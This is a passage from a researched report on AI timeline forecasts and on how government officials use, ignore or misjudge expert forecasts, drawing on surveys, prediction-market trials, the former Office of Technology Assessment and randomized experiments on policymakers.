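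A much smaller group now expects something similar within about a year. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very rapidly. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the expected date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and added new methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

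The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

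A surprise this large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows that the earlier model was missing something. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Several of their new methods also depend on information from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, a wide range for such an important number.

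Different definitions explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would easily pass LEAP's capability test, though it might be too expensive at first. LEAP's panellists answered before METR published its November estimate, and some would presumably give earlier dates now. People also disagree about how much can be inferred from test scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI uses his disagreement with Lifland to show how two people can expect similar test results and still disagree about AGI, if one thinks the results are weaker evidence of whether AI can replace people at work.

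One year of results did not settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo finished in the top tenth but overestimated progress on the test of machine-learning research, the skill most relevant to the group's main prediction.

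*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by AI models under human direction, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues take the agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. Yet survey respondents, traders and modellers had all watched the same AI systems improve, and many had read one another's forecasts. The shared shift is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected, but weaker evidence for any particular arrival date, because the target years of most long-range AGI forecasts have not yet arrived.

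### Do specialists know better than policymakers?

The tournament compared specialists with superforecasters and the public, but not with policymakers. Ministers and legislators rarely publish dated probabilities, so researchers have almost nothing to score. The public's forecasts are a poor substitute because ministers have briefings and staff that most people lack. LEAP's public sample expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Some ministers probably held views closer to the experts', and others may never have thought about the question.

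Official energy projections are the closest thing to a long public record, but energy specialists produced them. Their failure on solar power shows that specialists inside an official institution can miss a trend for years, but it is little evidence of whether the ministers who read the projections would have done better alone.

A civil servant with a spreadsheet can extend a cost trend, and simple rules like this have forecast well. A specialist is therefore worth consulting only if they know something more, such as which trend matters, whether it is about to change, or what a test score means in practice. Biologists did poorly at predicting when AI would pass a virology test, a question that required knowledge of AI as well as biology. Virologists also did poorly at forecasting the laboratory trial, which was much closer to their own work.

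Governments could collect the missing evidence cheaply by asking officials, specialists and generalists the same dated questions and publishing the scores. They could now include AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

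### Specialists' predictions about government

People who foresaw rapid progress in AI were much worse at foreseeing the political response. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that no event would serve as a "fire alarm" and make it common knowledge that the time had come to act. In many stories about the future from the same circle, governments did almost nothing while AI became dangerous.

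Governments reacted to AI in 2023, when it had still done relatively little harm. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the British government held an international summit on the subject, and Congress heard from far more witnesses on AI than the year before. The expectation that governments would barely notice was wrong, though Yudkowsky could reply that a burst of hearings is not common agreement to act. Theories of limited attention, which predict long neglect followed by a sudden jump in attention, would have been a better guide.

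Some specialists then overcorrected, and by late 2023 a few expected governments to adopt broad safety rules without much further campaigning and to tighten them as AI improved. Instead, in January 2025 President Trump began to undo measures taken under Biden's order. Predicting what politicians would do about AI, unlike predicting that they would take an interest in it, required knowing who would win the next election.

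Forecasters also overestimated how much voters would care about technology. In the 2025 survey, the median participant predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but only 0.625 percent did. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how often others do. The error matters because someone who expects voters to demand action soon has less reason to persuade officials directly.

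Forecasts of government action remain uncertain even when people who know government help make them. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that the US government would lead the project that first builds AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that this happens in the United States by 2035. The government would count as leading the project only if it controlled when training started and stopped and acquired the finished system. The policy experts' average estimate was 40 percent and the forecasters' was 28 percent. Participants' 90 percent ranges ran on average from 11 to 61 percent.

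The organisers gave participants a list of 35 earlier American innovations to consult, but the answer they could draw from it depended on which innovations seemed most like AI. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects on the list, such as very large engineering works, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Some participants expected competition with China to push the government into starting its own project, and others expected AI to advance too quickly for it to start one in time. Participants' final estimates were very close to those they had made beforehand. Eleven people are too few to show whether policy experts or forecasters understand the government better, and the answer may not be known until 2035.

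## What officials say about forecasts, and trials of forecasting inside government

Officials rarely publish forecasts that anyone can score, but researchers have asked them how much they know about new technologies and what stops them from acting on warnings. Most of these studies are small, and all record what officials say, which may differ from what they do.

### Surveys of state and local officials

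The largest of these surveys, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues' *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), covered 524 American county, city and township politicians in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Across both years, 52 percent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI at the time, and 30 percent said they would. Most (57 percent) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to read forecasts.

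Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent. Republican support rose most, from 43 to 68 percent. These changes fit theories in which a sudden, visible event moves officials more than a gradual trend does. But the press also covered AI heavily that year and AI researchers issued public warnings, and two surveys can't separate the effects of these from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

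Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's likely harms and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. A more convincing forecast of harm would therefore not necessarily lead the parties to agree on a response.

State legislators seem to have been more open to experts before AI became a party issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate under 2%. Those who replied were probably unusually interested in AI.

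In this early period, both parties supported AI measures and deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. Neither party was closely identified with the issue yet, so a bill's supporters could choose how to present it, for instance as a matter of insurance pricing rather than policing. Agreement became harder once lobbyists organised and legislators began to propose stricter rules. Specialists may therefore have the most influence early on, when few officials are paying attention.

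### The obstacles officials name

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 about how governments prepare for disasters that new technologies could cause. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams found interviewees by starting with trusted contacts, so the group included some very senior people but was not representative.

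Many interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would work. One person who had written AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a sudden international crisis involving AI. In late 2019, an epidemiologist who advised governments feared that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after something had happened, when it would be too late.

Several interviewees blamed short-term incentives. The epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat emergencies as unpredictable, one-off events. An international civil servant said staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have no incentive to look at risk, and instead respond to mandates from member states, the daily news and rival agencies that want a bigger budget.

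Another interviewee, who had left government research for civil society, put more weight on lack of time and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, an account of a competition to turn AI forecasts into four-page policy briefs, notes that an official may have only 15 minutes with a brief and must give advice within two days.

Incentives and lack of time call for different remedies. More time would not help an official whose career depends on this year's results, but an overloaded official might act if somebody else did the reading and drafting. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees helped a senior congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which put a significant sum into ethics research related to catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the aide's boss neither understood the subject nor cared about it. This is one person's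 account of their own success, but it suggests that a small measure can pass without an elected official believing the forecast behind it.

Interviewees also complained about unclear requests. One said that when a health ministry asks a treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will bring, but no standard definition exists. Another said that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" because it is closer to terms they already use.

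A clear request is even harder to make when experts disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped fund and organise the event. The report is not a survey, and under the meeting's rules readers cannot tell which views came from officials. According to the report, some people expect AGI this decade, others expect it in ten to 20 years, and others think the idea too vague or distant to deserve policymakers' attention. Speakers also defined AGI differently, one as mental labour limited only by computing power and another as a system that greatly speeds up AI research.

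Participants still broadly agreed on the need for "no-regrets" steps, meaning preparations that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. The federation's list includes independent testing of AI systems, war games and a coordination office partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. A war game is cheap enough to satisfy the cost–loss rule even if the probability of harm is low. A new government-wide office is harder to defend as "no-regrets", because it would take money and senior staff from other work even if the danger never came.

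### Accounts from people who brief officials

People who warn officials about AI describe the same obstacles, but they have their own interests. Jack Clark, for example, co-founded Anthropic, which sells AI and would have to obey any rules on it. In 2025 Clark asked readers to imagine a senior policymaker whose morning already includes a war in Europe, rising prices, US-China tension, and a classified briefing on planned attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells the policymaker that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone may die.

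Clark then considers a policymaker who acts. If the measures work, they prevent or delay a catastrophe that most people never knew about, and nobody can easily tell whether they helped. The adviser who asked for them says they were the bare minimum and the danger has grown since, so the policymaker never learns how much would be enough. Clark says this is not an excuse for policymakers, but an account that makes weak regulation look understandable is also convenient for an AI company.

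The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in 2026 that most people who organise AI summits or work on them at international bodies have never had a basic conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a rough impression from the writer's own meetings, and the writer tells readers to discount it because CeSIA does this kind of work. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's hacking ability in 2026, ministers' staff were more willing to discuss cyberattacks, but they went no further and often asked whether the claims were hype.

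Some officials may never have heard the forecast that campaigners think they are ignoring, and campaigners may be partly responsible. The head of CeSIA says that among think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely in private, nearly all obscure the subject in public, and that CeSIA itself removed a page about risks from its website. According to the essay, other officials have heard the argument and rejected it. Campaigners, whose job is persuasion, may easily mistake this disagreement for ignorance.

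CeSIA's head recommends repeating a message, ideally through several independent people. Repetition can draw more attention to an issue, but five groups that have read the same research provide little more evidence than one.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created its own specialist adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, to give it early indications of the benefits and harms of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 reports, background papers and other products, or more than 30 a year. The office mostly described likely effects and policy choices instead of giving dated probabilities, so it left no track record like those from forecasting tournaments.

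The Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports for the congressional committees that requested them and released them to the public at the same time. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work, according to the office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. A report occasionally had a clearly identifiable effect on Congress, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. The Congressional Research Service credits the office with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and national security, among other subjects.

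Congress closed the office in 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the closure would save $22 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs. Critics had complained that the office's reports took too long to keep pace with legislation, that some were biased, and that other organisations already did the same work. But the office also had admirers in the Republican majority that closed it. The day before it shut, Houghton (1995), a Republican representative, praised its staff in *In Memoriam*, a tribute in the Congressional Record.

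John Gibbons, who directed the Office of Technology Assessment for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," in a news report reproduced under the title *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Some critics complained of nearly the opposite, that the office served only a narrow group in Congress. If either account is right, few members would have valued the office enough to fight for its budget.

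Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over some of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science office that it planned to expand from 49 to 140 analysts.

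### Forecasting inside US intelligence

In 2010, American intelligence agencies tried a quicker method, launching a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded options that paid out if an event happened. If an option that would pay $1.00 traded at $0.60, that price implied a 60 percent chance of the event. Participants traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

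*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the prediction market produced an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its lifetime, which is at most one citation for every 9,500 forecasts.

Samotin and colleagues find this surprising because earlier research had found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed that finding. To compare the reports with the market, the earlier researchers had asked five analysts who had not written the reports to make their own forecasts on the same questions, then infer probabilities from the reports. The result therefore depends partly on how well these analysts guessed what the reports' writers meant.

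Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the agencies' forecasting projects. They sorted the answers into five possible obstacles, and an answer could count towards more than one:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
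| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that users could not follow | 8% |

These shares come from a question about how to make future projects permanent, so they show which remedies people wanted and are only indirect evidence of why the market failed.

Interviewees said that no agency was responsible for getting the prediction market's forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency decided that running a finished system was outside its remit, and funding ended in 2020. Analysts also had reasons to avoid the market, since it gave senior people's views no extra weight and could leave a record of who had been wrong. One analyst said they "truly did not know it was valuable at all".

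Another interviewee said that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Under the cost–loss rule, the difference changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 20 and 40 percent of the loss it would prevent. Officials should act on either forecast if the precaution costs 5 percent of the loss, and wait on either if it costs 60 percent. Forecasters who want officials to read their work should therefore find out how likely an event must be before officials would act, and only then spend effort on precision.

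For future efforts, interviewees usually suggested a senior "champion", ideally someone who controlled funding and would ask to see the crowd's forecast. Sixty percent also wanted to require analysts to mention the forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat this requirement as a formality.

The research agency also sponsored a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. A team called the Good Judgment Project won, with forecasts more accurate than the market's. The team gave more weight to forecasts from people with good track records, then moved the group's average further from 50 percent. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, gives the example of the team's algorithm raising an average of 80 percent to 95 percent and lowering an average of 30 percent to 15 percent.

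Squaring the odds has nearly the same effect. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The reason is that each person holds only part of the group's information, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. None of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in finished intelligence reports.

### Cosmic Bazaar and its American partner

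The American competitions inspired Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting competition the British government launched in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies competing to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. They could use only public information. In its first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly each month.

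The team that ran Cosmic Bazaar belonged to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers and senior officials, so the platform's owner was close to its intended readers. By 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023), a platform that produced forecasts for the US government, announced that both platforms would ask the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet.

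The British government did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the forecasts were or whether ministers used them. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* says that Britain has closed its internal forecasting market. The essay, by a former Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organisation called the Swift Centre, does not name the market or say when it closed, but the market is probably Cosmic Bazaar.

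INFER later moved to the think tank RAND and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025 RAND wanted to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting project on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but RAND has since closed it and left a public archive. One complaint about the American intelligence market was that its probabilities came without reasons. According to RAND's archive, forecasters on this project submitted 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written explanations, so a lack of reasons is unlikely to explain why it ended.

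The Swift Centre's director thinks forecasters misunderstand how advice reaches ministers. If a submission contained a raw percentage, a minister's private office or a senior official would probably send it back as too technical. The director sees more value in asking colleagues for numbers during a meeting, because two people who both said "likely" may discover their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. The Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops for government teams, so its director has an interest in this conclusion.

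*Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a new crowd-forecasting system in US intelligence, with officials from bodies such as the National Security Council helping to write the questions. This could make the answers more useful, but the Swift Centre's director reports that senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. Forecasters might help these officials most by giving them a list of questions.

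### AI institutes

Some governments now employ specialists to test AI systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Repeated tests can show a trend in capabilities, which officials can extend into a forecast without polling a crowd.

The institute's staff also help to run the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. To help policymakers see the range of outcomes, they added scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They think AI progress by 2030 could plausibly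 slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and acting late may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it, but officials don't get the clear request that Nathan and Hyams's interviewees found missing.

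A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By May, METR had found that one new model could complete tasks that would take a person just over three hours, with 80 percent reliability.

The American counterpart, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues mention the new name as a sign of shifting federal policy, but it is little evidence of whether the testing has changed. Nobody appears to have counted how often ministers or members of Congress use either institute's findings.

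### RAND's advice and the record of these trials

In their RAND review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and stop looking for the right date for AGI's arrival. They recommend scenarios, forecasts of what each policy would change, and "triggers" (observable developments that would make officials reassess their plans). The advice is mainly for the US government.

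In July 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI over the next four years (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a rapid take-off. Scenarios suit busy ministers because they contain no percentages that a private office might remove. Without probabilities, however, officials cannot use the cost–loss rule to decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

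fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* found little evidence that foresight methods such as scenarios work, partly because the people who use them have shown little interest in testing them. As Britain found after its 2016 pandemic exercises, a rehearsal can identify a problem without making anyone fix it.

Conditional forecasts are a better answer to decision-makers' lack of interest. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent chance of an event tells an official nothing about whether a policy would change it. Let p₀ be the probability of harm without the policy and p₁ the probability with it. The policy is worth its cost when:

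p₀ − p₁ > C/L

Suppose that the chance of a harm is 20 percent without a policy and 15 percent with it. The policy is worth adopting only if it costs less than 5 percent of the full loss the harm would cause. An official who saw only the 20 percent figure and assumed that the policy would work completely would be willing to spend up to 20 percent of that loss, four times what the policy is worth.

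Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones because forecasters can score only the prediction whose condition came true. Participants may also treat the condition as evidence about other events. For example, if they think a government would adopt emergency rules only after an alarming discovery, they may give a higher probability of harm with the rules than without them, even if they believe the rules would help. Question writers have to specify that everything else known at the time of the decision stays the same.

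Triggers can reduce delay. In the earlier example of a trend that doubles every six months, officials took 18 months to draft and adopt a measure, and by then the trend had grown eightfold. If they agreed on the trigger and drafted the measure in advance, and needed only six months to adopt it, the trend would just double. But if they assessed the trend once a year, they could notice almost 12 months late that it had reached the trigger. That is enough time for nearly two more doublings, which is why Sarma and colleagues want much more frequent monitoring.

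One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, which independent organisations could test for. Another is AI carrying out more than half of AI research, which outsiders would struggle to measure. AI companies are best placed to track it, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not want to share such figures while its rivals keep theirs secret.

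Even when a trigger is measured well, someone must have a duty to respond to it. Sarma and colleagues expect this to require direction from senior officials, and Samotin and colleagues' interviewees wanted a champion for much the same reason. But a champion can leave office, and one interviewee thought only a legal requirement would last. The Office of Technology Assessment had such a requirement in a law that is still in force, but Congress has not funded the office since 1995.

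## Experiments on how policymakers respond to information

Officials may not know why they acted on one warning and ignored another, or may prefer not to say. Instead of asking them, researchers can give different information to randomly chosen groups of officials and compare what they do next. Most such experiments concern ordinary government programmes, such as school meals or tax collection, but one concerns AI.

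### Noticing an email about AI

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. In this experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), each office was randomly assigned one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI mainly as a matter of competition or of ethics.

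Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar for state legislators, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, 64 would have engaged with expert information and 67 with a story.

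Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories engage legislators as well as expertise does, even on a technical subject. The small gap between the two fits poorly with Herbert Simon's idea that emotion is what interrupts a busy mind, which would predict a clear advantage for stories. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

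The experiment shows that outsiders can get an office to look at an unfamiliar technology, but it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A curious assistant may have clicked without telling the legislator, and people also open messages they disagree with. Clicks are also weak evidence that an office would act, since clicking takes almost no effort, while a bill takes months of work and makes enemies. Part of the increase may not be due to the expertise or the story, because the control group had only an organisation's website to visit, which is less tempting than a particular story or fact sheet.

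### Believing evidence

*Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Nathan Lee, 2022) found that American local and state policymakers, on average, moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. In a national survey, Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats.

*Biased Policy Professionals* reports a less encouraging result from experiments on staff at the World Bank and Britain's former aid department. Their ideological leanings led them to favour evidence that confirmed what they already thought, although their job was to promote impartial decisions. They also responded differently to the same outcomes depending on whether the researchers described them as gains or losses. The two findings about ideology could both be true if ideology leads people to change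 their views less than they should when evidence is unwelcome, but doesn't stop them changing their views altogether. Discussion with colleagues may reduce some of these biases.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that mayors in Brazil were willing to pay for evidence. The first of its two experiments involved 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores, then could buy the result of a real study with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for large studies than for small ones.

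Officials who saw a result moved their guesses part of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their views or responded more to good news about the programme than to bad.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a preference for good news. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21 percent were policymakers, mainly mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment before and after seeing hypothetical study results.

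Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayes' rule, which sets how far a person should move for a given result. For beliefs and results that follow a bell curve, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the official should expect a rise of 3 points. If the standard error is 2, k is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should expect a rise of 2.4 points.

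Respondents changed their estimates more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse by the same amount. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, although the evidence for this was weaker, with only one of the three main tests statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville calculated that, after six typical studies, respondents with these tendencies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, when Bayes' rule gives 4.1, and their 95 percent range would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

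In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, policymakers showed no more bias than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain despite knowing less about the research. The sample included only about 84 policymakers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in bias.

The disagreement over good news may come from the methods, since Hjort and colleagues collected single guesses and Vivalt and Coville collected whole distributions. The disagreement matters for technology forecasts because a forecast of harm is bad news. Neither experiment tested responses to such forecasts, but if officials are as optimistic about technologies as Vivalt and Coville's respondents were about programmes, they will believe a promised benefit more readily than an equally well-supported warning.

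Vivalt and Coville found that respondents took more account of a result's precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. The mayors in Hjort and colleagues' experiment also gave more weight to larger studies, though probably less than Bayes' rule would require.

### Judging size and probability

Officials also need a sense of scale to compare a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured how much more officials valued a programme when it achieved more. The participants were 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies (Office of Evaluation Sciences, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*). The programmes differed in scope, the outcome they changed and how long the effect lasted, three features that Bell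 and Toma (2021) had listed when they preregistered the trial.

Toma and Bell report the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in a programme's perceived value for each 1 percent change in its impact. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the impact would double the value. The federal employees' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the value by only about 26 percent (2^0.33 = 1.26). The general public's elasticity was lower, at 0.21. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who said they had experience with evaluation were no more sensitive than others.

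If officials judged losses in the same way, a loss 100 times bigger than another would seem only about 4.6 times as bad. Suppose that a precaution costs a tenth of the smaller loss, so it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 10 percent. If the same precaution would prevent the larger loss, it is worth taking above 0.1 percent, but these officials would take it only above about 2.2 percent. This extends Toma and Bell's result far beyond the programmes they tested, so it is only an illustration of how such an error could affect decisions about rare disasters.

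Toma and Bell also tested two simple aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined the features of each programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised policymakers' elasticity by 0.20, which would put it at about 0.53, well below 1.

Officials also misjudge probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

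Such overconfidence can lead officials to act too little or too much. At a cost–loss ratio of 0.2, an official who puts a danger at 10 percent will wait, but should act if a third of the dangers rated that way are real. At a ratio of 0.7, an official who puts a danger at 90 percent will act, but should wait if only 57 percent of such dangers are real. Friedman found larger errors in high estimates, so officials were especially prone to believe things that were false, which could make them too receptive to some warnings.

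The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 participants would have scored by always answering 50 percent. At the start of some surveys, Friedman showed a randomly chosen group a description of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Reading it took about two minutes and improved the average score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it, but this was still worse than 0.25. The surveys measured quick judgements, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions.

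Officials may do better with a forecaster's numbers than with their own. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. A private office that removes the percentage from a minister's briefing may therefore change the minister's decision. However, an official who wants more information about a warning may also act on it later, which the forecaster may not want.

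The same three researchers found that professionals became more overconfident when they had to express their estimates as numbers. In Friedman's later, much larger study, it made no meaningful difference whether officials answered in numbers or in phrases such as "almost certain". The later study is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that asking officials for numbers does little harm.

### Acting on a briefing

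A few experiments measured decisions as well as opinions. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their respondents to divide a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out the choice of one respondent selected at random. Respondents who saw larger effects for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wider confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. People who update their beliefs imperfectly can therefore still respond sensibly to uncertainty when allocating money.

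Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for a group of lawmakers interested in veterans' affairs in a southern US state. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer describes briefing each of 76 legislators on four veterans' bills chosen at random from 16. The briefings explained the problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. Zelizer then compared how often legislators cosponsored these bills (publicly added their names in support).

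Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. That is one extra signature for about every 19 bills Zelizer explained. Each meeting covered four bills and lasted about 15 minutes, so gaining one signature took about five meetings.

One of the bills had a serious drafting error, and briefings reduced support for it. Without a briefing, 78 percent of legislators cosponsored the bill and 93 percent voted for it. Both shares were about 16 percentage points lower among legislators Zelizer briefed. This is only one bill, which Zelizer picked out after seeing the results, and the fall in cosponsorship could be due to chance. But it is some evidence that legislators responded to the content of the briefings and not just to being visited.

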